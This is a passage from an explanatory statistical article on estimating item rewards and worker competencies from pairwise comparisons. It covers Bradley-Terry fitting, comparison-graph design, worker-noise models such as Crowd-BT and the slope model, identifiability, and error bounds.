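# Estimation error in recovering latent rewards and worker competencies from pairwise comparisons

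## Latent rewards, workers and pairwise comparisons

A pairwise comparison is a judgement that one of two items is better than the other. Statisticians use these judgements to put numbers on properties that no instrument can measure directly, such as the taste of a roast or the quality of a language model's answer. They assume that each item i has a hidden number r_i, its reward, and that the people comparing items, called workers, tend to pick the one with the higher reward. Each worker s also has a hidden competency β_s, which describes how closely their choices follow the rewards. The statistical problem is to estimate both the rewards and the competencies from the same judgements, and to determine how large the errors are likely to be.

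Each record lists the winning item, the losing item and the worker who chose between them. A dataset consists of N such records about K items from M workers. A record does not include whether the worker was right or how much better the winner was.

Much of this data comes from crowdsourced labelling. In *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) considered tasks such as sorting texts into the twelve American school grades by reading difficulty, where workers can compare two texts more easily and quickly than they can assign a grade to one. Language model developers also ask workers to choose between two responses, and use the rewards inferred from these choices to guide fine-tuning. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out that workers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Scale AI vary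 widely in reliability, because some do not know the subject and others click quickly for the pay.

The worker may also be a language model. In *Who can we trust?* (2026), language-model judges compared every ordered pair of candidate summaries or responses, giving K(K − 1) comparisons for K candidates. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) covers the case where the items are also language models and the judges differ in reliability.

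### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard model leaves workers out. Item i beats item j with probability

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If items i and j have equal rewards, the probability that i is preferred to j is 50%. If i's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Each additional unit multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. Older papers use the positive number π_i = e^(r_i) and write the same probability as π_i/(π_i + π_j).

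The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes no probability. The data therefore cannot determine the zero of the scale, and researchers set it by convention, usually by requiring the rewards to sum to zero.

*A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) used normal noise instead, which in its simplest case gives P(i beats j) = Φ((r_i − r_j)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice. Their units differ slightly (a reward gap of 1 means a 76% chance of winning under Thurstone's model), so raw rewards from the two models aren't directly comparable.

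### Maximum likelihood with three items

*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) repeats a small example from Bradley's 1952 paper with Milton Terry. Two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets, and each judge compared each pair of diets five times, so K = 3, M = 2 and N = 30. The last column gives a pooled Bradley-Terry fit, one that ignores which judge made each comparison.

| Diet | Wins, judge 1 | Wins, judge 2 | Wins, both | Fitted reward, both |
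|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 0.00 |

The likelihood of a set of rewards is the probability that the model assigns to the observed choices given those rewards. It is the product of σ(r_winner − r_loser) over the thirty records. If all three rewards are zero, every factor is one half and the likelihood is 2^(−30). Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the rewards that make this product as large as possible. At the maximum, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. For example, diet 1 is expected to win 37% of its ten comparisons with diet 2 and 43% of its ten with diet 3, which adds up to its actual eight wins.

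The best-fitting rewards make these data only 1.7 times as probable as three equal rewards do, which is very weak evidence that the diets differ.

Sometimes no finite set of rewards maximizes the likelihood. Judge 1 preferred diet 1 once in ten tries. Had diet 1 lost that comparison as well, judge 1's likelihood would keep rising as r_1 fell, and the estimate of r_1 would diverge to minus infinity. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a unique finite maximum exists if and only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) restate this condition in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*.

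### The comparison graph and the limit on accuracy

Estimation error depends on which pairs the workers compared, as well as how many. The comparison graph has a node for each item and an edge between any two items that someone compared. If the graph splits into two separate pieces, the rewards of items in one piece cannot be estimated relative to those in the other, however many times workers compare the same pairs.

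The Laplacian matrix holds the same information in a form that one can calculate with. Its diagonal entry for an item is the number of comparisons that the item took part in, and its entry for two different items is minus the number of comparisons between them. For the pork data it is

```
 20  −10  −10
−10   20  −10
−10  −10   20
```

Every row sums to zero, which reflects the fact that adding a constant to all rewards changes nothing. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore always zero. The second-smallest, written λ_2, measures how well the graph hangs together: it is 30 here, and it would be zero if the graph were in pieces. (Some authors, among them Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, divide the whole matrix by N, so their eigenvalues do not grow with the data.)

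If the judges had never compared diets 1 and 2, and had split the same thirty comparisons between the other two pairs, fifteen each, the graph would still be connected. But λ_2 would drop to 15, and diets 1 and 2 would be linked only through diet 3. Han and colleagues compare the graph to an electrical network in which each comparison is a wire. The error in r_i − r_j depends mainly on the resistance between i and j, so it is small when many short parallel routes between them keep the resistance low.

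Converting this into an error in reward units requires the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine a parameter. In the Bradley-Terry model, a single comparison with win probability p contributes p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even match, 0.20 at a reward gap of 1, 0.10 at a gap of 2, and below 0.02 at a gap of 4, where the worker's answer is almost certain beforehand. Thurstone had already warned that observed proportions of .99 and .55 are not equally reliable and should not carry equal weight.

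The information matrix for all the rewards is again a Laplacian, with n_ij p_ij(1 − p_ij) in place of the plain count n_ij, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) writes it out. With the fitted pork rewards it is

```
 4.78  −2.32  −2.45
−2.32   4.78  −2.45
−2.45  −2.45   4.91
```

By the Cramér-Rao bound, no unbiased estimator can have a smaller variance than the inverse of this matrix, taken among rewards that sum to zero. For the gap between diets 1 and 2, the bound on the standard error is 0.53 and the estimated gap is 0.54, so the data are consistent with a true gap of zero or of 1. Under the alternative design without direct comparisons, this bound rises to 0.74, while the bounds for the other two gaps stay at about 0.52.

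Mean squared error is the squared difference between each estimated reward and the true one, averaged over the items and over imagined repetitions of the experiment. It equals the variance plus the square of the bias, where bias is the part of the error that does not average out over repetitions. For the pork data, the bound gives a mean squared error of about 0.09, or a typical error of 0.30 per reward, which is large given that the fitted rewards range only from −0.27 to 0.27. Other measures of accuracy depend only on whether the estimates put the items in the right order.

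If the mix of pairs stays the same, variance is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so halving the standard error takes four times as many. Reducing the standard error from 0.53 to 0.1 would take around 850 comparisons among the three items.

The bound does not strictly apply to maximum likelihood, which is slightly biased in finite samples, but the discrepancy seems small. *Rank Centrality* (2012) reports simulations in which the root mean squared error of maximum likelihood was almost indistinguishable from the bound at every setting tried, though it measured error in the weights e^(r_i), not in the rewards.

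### Three sources of error

The error discussed so far comes from having too few comparisons. It shrinks as N grows, and we can predict its size from the Fisher information. This is not true of two other sources of error.

One source of error is a wrong model. Judge 1 put diet 1 last by a wide margin, and judge 2 put it first. Bradley tests whether they share one set of rewards and gets a chi-square above 8 on two degrees of freedom, which would happen less than 2% of the time if they did. The same analysis of the pooled data finds no sign that the diets differ. The pooled fit gives the three roasts similar rewards because the judges' opposed opinions nearly cancel, and a thousand more tastings by these judges would only estimate more precisely a compromise that neither of them holds. The right model is not obvious, because thirty comparisons are too few to show whether the judges have different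 tastes or share one set of rewards that one of them follows badly.

A wrong model can also distort the scale while leaving the order intact. Suppose workers draw their answers from the Bradley-Terry model but report the opposite one time in ten. A true gap of 2 then produces a win rate of 80% instead of 88%, which the plain formula converts to a gap of 1.4. A true gap of 4 comes out at about 2, however large N is. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models used as judges. The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for a judge reversing its verdict on two nearly equal items, and the noise averages out. Errors on pairs that are far apart compress the recovered scale and give a worse ranking from the same number of comparisons.

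The remaining source of error is the optimiser, which searches for the maximum and may stop in the wrong place. Bradley shows the successive estimates for a taste test with four products and 372 comparisons. The estimated gap between the strongest and weakest products is 1.09 after one pass and 1.57 at convergence. The standard error of that gap, which reflects the limited data, is about 0.18, so stopping after one pass would have caused an error more than twice as large.

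For the plain Bradley-Terry model, Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, proves that the classical iteration reaches the likelihood's unique maximum from any starting point, as long as Ford's condition holds. The iteration can be slow, and *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) studies variants that are typically much faster. The guarantee no longer holds when the competencies are also unknown. Shejole and colleagues note that the likelihood is then no longer concave, so it may have more than one peak, and a routine can settle on a lower one.

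### From Thurstone to Crowd-BT

Thurstone started by observing that a person who compares the same two specimens twice may give different answers. His examples were grey values, lifted weights and samples of handwriting, and he used this inconsistency as the unit of measurement.

The logistic model came from chess. Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. He proposed what is now called the Bradley-Terry model, fitted it by maximum likelihood and gave the iteration that Hunter later analysed. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, which dates the paper a year earlier, describes how Zermelo tried the model on the New York tournament of 1924. The subject then received little attention for about 25 years. Bradley and Terry arrived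 at the same model in 1952 without citing Zermelo, and perhaps without knowing of his paper. Elo chess ratings are also based on this model.

Bradley and Terry could test whether groups of judges disagreed, but they had no parameter for how good a judge was. This became a pressing problem when crowdsourcing brought in many judges of unknown competence. Volkovs and Zemel (2012), in *A Flexible Generative Model for Preference Aggregation*, proposed a model of pairwise comparisons that, as Chen and colleagues read it, expresses a worker's quality as a noise variance. Chen and colleagues objected that a variance cannot distinguish a spammer, who answers at random, from someone who reliably picks the worse item. Their own model, Crowd-BT, gives each worker a probability of agreeing with the true preference and estimates those probabilities together with the rewards. A worker whose probability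 is one half has no influence on the rewards, and the choices of a worker whose probability is near zero count in reverse.

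## Choosing a model of worker competency

Crowd-BT is one of several models that add worker competency to the Bradley-Terry formula. These models assume different reasons for a worker picking the worse item. The worker may not have seen the difference clearly, may have seen it and reported the opposite, may not have been looking, or may have cared about something other than the rewards. Each reason leads to a different pattern of mistakes.

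### The slope model and the flip model

The slope model multiplies the reward gap by the worker's competency:

P(worker s prefers i to j) = σ(β_s(r_i − r_j)).

A competency of 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model, 0 gives a coin toss, and a negative value means that the worker tends to pick the worse item. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, derive the slope model from Thurstone's idea that perception is noisy. Each time worker s looks at item i, they perceive r_i + ε_i/β_s, where ε_i is fresh random noise, so doubling their competency halves the noise. They choose whichever item looks better, which means they prefer i to j when ε_j − ε_i is less than β_s(r_i − r_j). If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the difference between two draws is logistic, which gives the slope model. Normal noise gives Φ(β_s(r_i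 − r_j)/√2) instead.

Noise cannot have a negative size, so a negative β_s for adversarial workers needs a separate justification. Jin and colleagues suppose that an adversarial worker values item i at C − r_i, for some constant C. The constant cancels when the worker compares two items, leaving the same formula with a negative β_s. The size of β_s then describes how finely the worker can tell items apart, and its sign describes whether the worker tends to choose the item with the higher or the lower reward.

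In the flip model of Crowd-BT, the worker draws an answer from the Bradley-Terry model and reports it truthfully with probability η_s:

P(worker s prefers i to j) = η_s σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − η_s) σ(r_j − r_i).

This equals 1/2 + (2η_s − 1)(σ(r_i − r_j) − 1/2), so lower truthfulness squeezes the Bradley-Terry curve vertically towards one half, whereas lower competency in the slope model stretches it horizontally. A worker with a small positive slope will still get almost every comparison right if the reward gap is large enough, but a flipper with η_s above one half is never right with probability greater than η_s.

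The table gives the probability of picking the better item for a worker whose slope is 0.5 and for a flipper who is truthful 75% of the time.

| Reward gap | Slope model, β = 0.5 | Flip model, η = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 56% |
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 73% | 69% |
| 4 | 88% | 74% |
| 8 | 98% | 75% |

The columns agree at small gaps because the two curves have the same slope at zero, which is β/4 in the slope model and (2η − 1)/4 in the flip model. Even with the rewards known exactly, it would take about 20,000 comparisons at a gap of 1 for the two win rates to differ by two standard errors, but only about 40 at a gap of 4. We therefore cannot tell which model is right from a dataset of close pairs, although the choice makes little difference for those pairs.

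The models also differ in how much a single absurd answer changes the fit. Suppose a careful worker clicks the wrong button one time in twenty. For two items whose rewards differ by 8, the flip model with η = 0.95 gives a 5% chance that this worker picks the worse one, while the slope model with β = 1 gives about one chance in 3,000. One such slip would noticeably lower the worker's fitted slope, or pull the two estimated rewards together, but it would barely change a flip fit.

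The "true preference" in Chen and colleagues' model is a random draw from the Bradley-Terry model, so even a perfectly truthful worker picks the lower-reward item 27% of the time when the rewards differ by 1. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) explains that this can make sense because some users honestly prefer a document that most users like less, so the right answer varies from person to person. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) likewise interprets the Bradley-Terry probability as the share of the crowd that prefers item i. The flip model adds misreporting to this honest disagreement, whereas the slope model attributes all the randomness to noisy perception.

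Jin and colleagues object that flipping is not part of Thurstone's account and does not extend easily to workers who rank three or more items at once. The slope model does extend, because a worker can sort any number of noisy impressions. For pairwise data, these objections are mainly about elegance. It matters more whether workers' mistakes become rare as the gap between the items' rewards grows.

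### Guessing

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a model called BBQ for people who evaluate the output of generative models and sometimes rush, guess or lose focus. The worker follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q_s and otherwise tosses a fair coin:

P(worker s prefers i to j) = q_s σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − q_s)/2.

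Algebraically, this is the flip model with η restricted to between 1/2 and 1. Half of the coin tosses give the answer the worker would have drawn from the Bradley-Terry model anyway. The worker therefore reports that answer with probability q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2, and the opposite answer with probability (1 − q)/2. These are η and 1 − η in the flip model, with η = (1 + q)/2. For example, a worker who guesses half the time is equivalent to the 75% truthful flipper in the table.

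Since q is a probability, η = (1 + q)/2 cannot fall below one half, so BBQ cannot describe an adversarial worker. A worker with η = 0.1, for example, would need q = −0.8. The closest BBQ can come is q = 0, which discards all the worker's answers, whereas the flip model would count them in reverse. Such workers need not be malicious; Chen and colleagues point out that they may have misunderstood the criterion, for example by choosing the easier text when the task asked for the harder one.

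BBQ's assumption that no worker does worse than chance has the advantage of ruling out a reversed ranking. Without it, replacing every reward r by −r and every η by 1 − η in the flip model changes no probability, so the data fit a ranking and its reverse equally well.

### Workers with biases

A worker who always clicks the item on the left is neither noisy nor dishonest in the sense of the models above. Bugakova and colleagues propose FactorBT for workers like this. With probability a_s the worker answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, and otherwise they respond to irrelevant features of the task:

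P(worker s prefers i to j) = a_s σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − a_s) σ(x · b_s).

Here x lists the features, and b_s describes how strongly the worker reacts to each. A feature might be 1 if item i is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. Others could record the background design or whether a page of search results contains a colourful but irrelevant picture.

At a reward gap of 1, a worker who considers the items 60% of the time and otherwise clicks left with probability 95% picks the better item 82% of the time if it is on the left and 46% if it is on the right. If the items are placed on random sides, the average is 64%, the same as for a BBQ worker with q = 0.6.

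Bugakova and colleagues criticise Crowd-BT for treating biased workers as random, with η near 0.5, and so learning nothing from their answers. That is true for a worker who always clicks left, but the worker in this example would get η = 0.8. FactorBT has an advantage here because it can weigh this worker's left and right answers differently. Suppose one item is better by 1, but we don't know which. If the worker picks the item on the right, against their habit, FactorBT multiplies the odds that it is the better one by 2.5, almost as much as for an unbiased worker (2.7). If they pick the item on the left, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. BBQ multiplies them by 1.8 in both cases.

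To account for a worker's habit of clicking one side, FactorBT needs each item's position, which a record of winner, loser and worker does not include. Random placement matters even more when positions are missing, because if one item always appears on the left, a habit of clicking left is indistinguishable from a preference for that item.

BARP (Bias-Aware Ranking from Pairwise comparisons) deals with workers who favour a group of items. As Shejole and colleagues write it, the probability is

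σ(r_i − r_j + θ_s(g_i − g_j)),

where g_i is 1 if item i belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. Imagine that workers judge which of two faces is older, and that one of them adds θ = 1 to every man. If the man is really older by 1, the worker says so 88% of the time. If the woman is older by 1, the worker is right only half the time. When both faces are men or both are women, the bias cancels. A large enough gap also overrides it, whereas a FactorBT worker who is following the layout ignores the items however far apart they are.

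BARP's formula can identify a worker's bias only relative to the biases of other workers. Adding a constant c to the reward of every item in the group and subtracting c from every θ_s leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If every worker overestimates men's ages by the same amount, the comparisons have the same probabilities as if the men were older and nobody were biased. Only outside information, such as birth dates, can distinguish the two cases.

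### Human workers and machine judges

The models suit different kinds of worker.

| Model | Chance of picking the better item at a very large gap | Worker it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, β > 0 | 100% | Pays attention but cannot resolve small differences |
| Flip | η | Misreports some answers, or misread the instructions |
| Guessing | (1 + q)/2 | Pays attention to only some of the comparisons |
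| FactorBT | 98% or 62% in the example, depending on the side | Sometimes responds to the layout |
| BARP | 100% | Considers every item but favours a group |

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* argues for the slope model when the workers are language models, on the grounds that they rarely act adversarially and differ mainly in how well they distinguish items of similar quality. In a deliberately mixed panel of eight judges, the fitted competencies ranged from 0.046 to 3.511. At a reward gap of 0.5, the least competent judge would pick the better item 51% of the time and the most competent 85%.

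These numbers support the claim that judges differ greatly in discrimination, but they don't rule out adversarial judges, because the fit allowed only positive competencies. A judge that consistently preferred the worse answers would have received an estimated competency near zero, like one that answers at random.

A slope also cannot represent every fault of language-model judges. Their verdicts may depend on which response comes first, so that the probability of preferring i in one order and the probability of preferring j in the other do not add up to 1. *Who can we trust?* handles this before fitting by averaging each judge's probability that i is better over the two orders. Averaging removes the effect of position, but not the effect of a preference for longer responses, which a judge has in either order.

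The slope model is therefore a reasonable default for machine judges whose answers have been balanced for position. The case for it is weaker with anonymous human crowds, because people click carelessly on easy pairs and misread instructions, and the flip model accounts for both errors.

### What the slope model can identify

In the slope model, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the zero of the reward scale is arbitrary. Competencies add two more ambiguities. Each product β_s(r_i − r_j) stays the same if we double every reward gap and halve every competency, or if we reverse the sign of all the rewards and all the competencies. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* proves that these three ambiguities are the only ones, as long as the rewards are not all equal.

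Stated precisely, suppose that at least two rewards differ and at least one competency is not zero. Two sets of parameters (r, β) and (r′, β′) give the same probability for every worker and every pair if and only if there are constants a ≠ 0 and b such that

r′_i = a r_i + b for every item, and β′_s = β_s/a for every worker.

Replacing each reward r_i with a r_i + b and each competency β_s with β_s/a gives the same probabilities, because (β_s/a)(a r_i + b − a r_j − b) = β_s(r_i − r_j).

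For the other direction, suppose all the probabilities agree. Since σ is strictly increasing, its arguments must agree too:

β_s(r_i − r_j) = β′_s(r′_i − r′_j) for every s, i and j.

Let s be a worker with β_s ≠ 0. For a pair with different rewards, the left side is not zero, so β′_s cannot be zero either. Let a = β_s/β′_s. Dividing by β′_s gives r′_i − r′_j = a(r_i − r_j) for every pair. For a fixed j, let b = r′_j − a r_j. Then r′_i = a r_i + b for every item.

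Any other worker t must also satisfy β_t(r_i − r_j) = β′_t(r′_i − r′_j) = β′_t a(r_i − r_j). Dividing by r_i − r_j for a pair with different rewards gives β′_t = β_t/a, which completes the proof. The proof also covers spammers, since β_t = 0 implies β′_t = 0.

If all the rewards are equal, every worker prefers each item half the time, whatever their competency, so an expert and a spammer produce data with the same distribution. Likewise, if every worker is a spammer, the data contain no information about the rewards.

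Shejole and colleagues describe the same structure with matrices. The products β_s r_i form an M × K matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another. This matrix determines the competencies and rewards, except for a constant factor that can be moved from one to the other. Fixing this factor and the zero of the rewards by convention leaves K + M − 2 free parameters. With a single worker, the factor absorbs the competency, and only the Bradley-Terry parameters remain.

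The theorem assumes that we know every worker's probabilities for every pair. Real workers compare only some pairs, and a connected comparison graph is then not enough to determine the rewards and competencies. Suppose worker 1 compares only A with B, worker 2 compares only B with C, and each prefers the first item 73% of the time. Competencies of 1 and 1 with reward gaps of 1 and 1 fit these rates exactly, but so do competencies of 2 and 0.5 with gaps of 0.5 and 2. Rescaling the rewards can't turn one solution into the other. If worker 1 also compared B with C, worker 1's two win rates would determine the ratio of the gaps, and worker 2's competency would follow.

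The flip model shares the scale ambiguity only approximately, when reward gaps are small. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant changes the shape of the curve, and no single change in η can compensate exactly at two different gap sizes. At small gaps, though, the compensation is nearly exact. For example, a worker who is truthful 75% of the time and faces a gap of 0.5 picks the better item 56% of the time, as does a fully truthful worker facing a gap of 0.25.

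### Two ways to fix the scale

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* requires the rewards to sum to zero and the competencies to have a geometric mean of 1. Shejole and colleagues also centre the rewards at zero, but then scale them to a root mean square of 1.

| Convention | Rewards | Competencies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 0 | 1, 0.25 |
| Competencies have geometric mean 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 2, 0.5 |
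| Rewards have root mean square 1 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 1.63, 0.41 |

All three rows describe the same workers. In each row, worker 1 prefers the top item to the middle one 88% of the time, and worker 2 does so 62% of the time. The ratios between reward gaps and between competencies are also the same in every row, but the size of an error in reward units depends on the convention. A standard error of 0.10 under the geometric-mean convention becomes 0.12 under the root-mean-square convention, so error figures from papers with different conventions are not directly comparable.

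The conventions also respond differently to changes in the data. If a third worker is added whose competency is 0.01 on the original scale, the rewards must shrink from 1, 0 and −1 to 0.27, 0 and −0.27 to keep the geometric mean of the competencies at 1, although the items haven't changed. The logarithm of such a small competency is also hard to estimate, which makes the scale of every reward more uncertain. The geometric-mean convention fails if a competency is zero or negative.

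Scaling the rewards to a root mean square of 1 avoids these problems, but makes the competencies depend on the choice of items. Adding a fourth item with the same reward as the middle one would lower worker 1's competency from 1.63 to 1.41. The scaling also conflicts with the range of −1 to 1 that Shejole and colleagues give for competency, because imposing both would rule out workers as competent as worker 1.

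Scaling and centring the rewards leave their sign undetermined. The geometric-mean convention fixes the sign, but only by assuming that every competency is positive. If some workers may be adversarial, the analyst needs either another assumption, usually that most workers do better than chance, or a few comparisons with known answers. Without either, if most workers misread the question, the estimated ranking is reversed and the few who understood it appear adversarial.

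### What competency measures

In the slope model, a worker's competency measures how sensitive their choices are to the ranking the model infers. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* warns against reading it as objective correctness, and the pork-tasting data from Bradley and Terry show why. A slope model fit to the two judges' thirty comparisons ranks diet 1 last, as judge 1 did. It gives judge 2, who ranked diet 1 first, a competency about −0.4 times that of judge 1. Reversing the signs of all the rewards and competencies gives an equally good fit, in which diet 1 is best and judge 1 is the adversary. If competencies had to be positive, the fit would push judge 2's to zero and treat them as a spammer, even though they may simply have liked diet 1.

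If three judges consistently prefer longer answers, a fourth consistently prefers accurate ones, and length is unrelated to accuracy, the fitted rewards will mostly follow length and the fourth judge will get a competency near zero. *Who can we trust?* acknowledges that no method without outside labels can distinguish a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority. However, a minority with very consistent answers can outweigh a larger group whose answers are close to random, because a group's influence on the likelihood grows with its consistency as well as its size.

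*Who can we trust?* compared the fitted competencies of eight language-model judges with their internal consistency and their agreement with human scores, using a benchmark of news summaries. Competency had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency, measured by how rarely a judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and 0.72 with agreement with human scores. This difference would be expected if competency measures consistency first and correctness only indirectly. It could also be chance, because with eight judges a correlation of 0.72 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.95.

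The judges in that study reported probabilities instead of plain choices, so a higher competency can reflect greater confidence rather than better judgment of quality. If one judge's log-odds are always twice another's, the first judge gets twice the competency, even though both prefer the same item in every pair. If each judge had only picked the item it preferred, their choices would have been identical and their competencies equal.

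## How reward error falls with more comparisons when workers are alike

If every worker has the same competency, it doesn't matter who made which comparison, and the pooled Bradley-Terry fit uses the right model. With the common competency set to 1 by convention, the error depends on K, N, which pairs the workers compare, and how far apart the rewards are, but not separately on the number of workers. For example, ten workers who make 500 independent comparisons each give the same accuracy as 500 workers who make ten each.

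### A rule of thumb

Suppose the pairs are drawn uniformly at random and the rewards are so close together that every answer is nearly a coin toss. Each comparison involves two items, so each item takes part in about 2N/K of them. Each of these contributes information p(1 − p) ≈ 1/4, for a total of N/(2K), and the variance is the reciprocal:

variance per item ≈ 2K/N.

This shortcut treats the opponents' rewards as known, but the full calculation gives almost the same answer. If all pairs are compared equally often, each pair is compared 2N/(K(K − 1)) times. Every non-zero eigenvalue of the Laplacian is then 2N/(K − 1), and the information is a quarter of that. The variance is therefore 2(K − 1)/N in each of the K − 1 directions left after constraining the rewards to sum to zero. Averaged over the K items, this is 2(K − 1)²/(KN). For the pork data, with K = 3 and N = 30, it gives 0.09, the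 same as the direct calculation.

With 100 items and 5,000 comparisons, the variance is 0.04 and the typical error is 0.2. The gap between two items then has a standard error of 0.28. An error of that size would give one of two equal items an estimated 57% win rate. Halving these errors takes 20,000 comparisons in total. In general, a typical error of ε takes N = 2K/ε² comparisons for K items, so doubling the number of items doubles the comparisons needed. Drawing the pairs at random, instead of using each equally often, raises the variance by about 2% in this example.

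### Wide reward gaps

Since p(1 − p) falls as the gap between two items' rewards grows, the rule of thumb underestimates the error when rewards are spread out. The table gives standard errors for 100 items with normally distributed rewards and 5,000 random comparisons.

| Standard deviation of the rewards | Error for an average item | Error for an item two standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
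| Near 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

The best items, often the ones of interest, have the least accurate estimates because they win nearly all their comparisons. In the last row, reducing the top item's error to 0.20 would take about 530 comparisons of that item instead of 100. Matching it with opponents of similar reward would require fewer comparisons, but a design that compares only near neighbours has a weakness that appears when we calculate the error for each pair.

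### Effective resistance and the choice of pairs

The comparison graph corresponds to an electrical network in which a pair compared n times is a resistor of 1/(n p(1 − p)) ohms. The effective resistance between items i and j, which is the resistance of the whole network measured between them, equals the Cramér-Rao bound on the variance of the estimated gap r_i − r_j. Resistances add in series, and their reciprocals add in parallel.

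In the circuit for the pork data, the entries of the information matrix give a direct resistance between diets 1 and 2 of 1/2.32 = 0.43, and a resistance through diet 3 of 1/2.45 + 1/2.45 = 0.82. The combined resistance in parallel is 0.28, and its square root is the standard error of 0.53 found earlier.

The same rules show how much the reward error depends on which pairs workers compare. Suppose workers make 5,000 comparisons among 100 items of nearly equal reward, using one of three designs. In the complete design, they compare every pair about once. In the star, they compare one central item with each of the others about 50 times. In the chain, they compare each item only with the next, also about 50 times.

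| Design | Error in the gap between compared items | Largest error in any gap | Typical error per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Star | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Chain | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.15 |

All three designs estimate the gaps between compared items equally well, but errors accumulate differently between items that nobody compared directly. Two outer items of the star are two steps apart, while the ends of the chain are 99 steps apart. The chain's variance per item is (K + 1)/3 times that of the complete design, so the chain would need about 168,000 comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.2. The star needs only about twice as many comparisons as the complete design if its central item has middling quality. If the central item's reward were 4 above the others, each comparison would carry a fourteenth as much information.

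A design can be accurate without including every pair. If each item is compared with ten others chosen at random, ten times each, the variance is only about 12% higher than for the complete design. Shah and colleagues recommend such sparse, well-connected graphs (expanders) when few comparisons can be made, because a complete design needs at least K(K − 1)/2 of them.

Comparing only near neighbours can also work if the neighbourhoods are wide enough. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) considers items on a line, each compared with every item up to a certain number of places away. Once that number is of order √K, where K is the number of items, distant items are nearly as easy to compare as close ones. For 10,000 items this suggests neighbourhoods of around 100 places, although the theorem does not specify the constant and its proof for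 maximum likelihood requires many comparisons per pair.

### Worst-case bounds

Unlike the Cramér-Rao bound used so far, minimax bounds cover all estimators, including biased ones. They describe how small the best possible estimator can make the error when the rewards are the hardest to estimate. Shah and colleagues prove such bounds under three assumptions: the pairs are fixed in advance, the graph is connected, and the rewards sum to zero and lie between −B and B for a known B.

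Their first bound is on the squared error of the estimated gap, averaged over the N comparisons. They call the square root of this average the Laplacian semi-norm of the error. The minimax value of the average is of order K/N for every connected graph. When rewards are close, the Fisher information gives the constant, and the average is 4(K − 1)/N, or 0.28² in all three rows of the table.

The second bound concerns the squared Euclidean norm, the sum of (r̂_i − r_i)² over all items, where r̂_i is the estimate of r_i. Maximum likelihood restricted to the range −B to B has an expected error of at most

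C K/λ_2,

where λ_2 comes from the Laplacian of raw counts and C depends only on B. With enough data, no estimator can do better than a constant times K²/N in the worst case, whatever the graph. Divided by K, this is K/N per item, the same scaling as the rule of thumb. The complete graph, the star and expanders all achieve it.

For the chain, the upper bound is of order K⁴/N and the lower bound is of order K³/N. The bounds differ because λ_2 describes only the worst direction of error. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the true rate is the sum of 1/λ_i over all non-zero eigenvalues, and they prove this for a simpler problem in which workers report noisy numerical differences. The resistance calculation supports the conjecture, since it gives a total of about 2K³/(3N) for the chain.

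The constants in the bounds depend strongly on B. One factor, 1/4 divided by p(1 − p) at the largest allowed gap of 2B, is 2.4 for B = 1 and 14 for B = 2. Without any limit on B, the minimax error is infinite. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* removes the need for a known limit by replacing the Laplacian with the Fisher information. In its bound, the loss from lopsided answers depends on the gaps between items that workers compared, not on the gap between the best and worst items.

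### Errors for particular pairs and for the worst item

The error for a particular pair can be large even when the average error is small. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) showed that when workers compare each connected pair many times, the best achievable relative error in the weights e^(r_i) scales with the square root of the graph's effective resistance, up to logarithmic factors. Chen then proved that, with enough data, the maximum-likelihood error in the reward gap between any two items is at most the square root of the effective resistance between them, times a logarithmic factor and a factor that depends on the largest reward gap between compared items.

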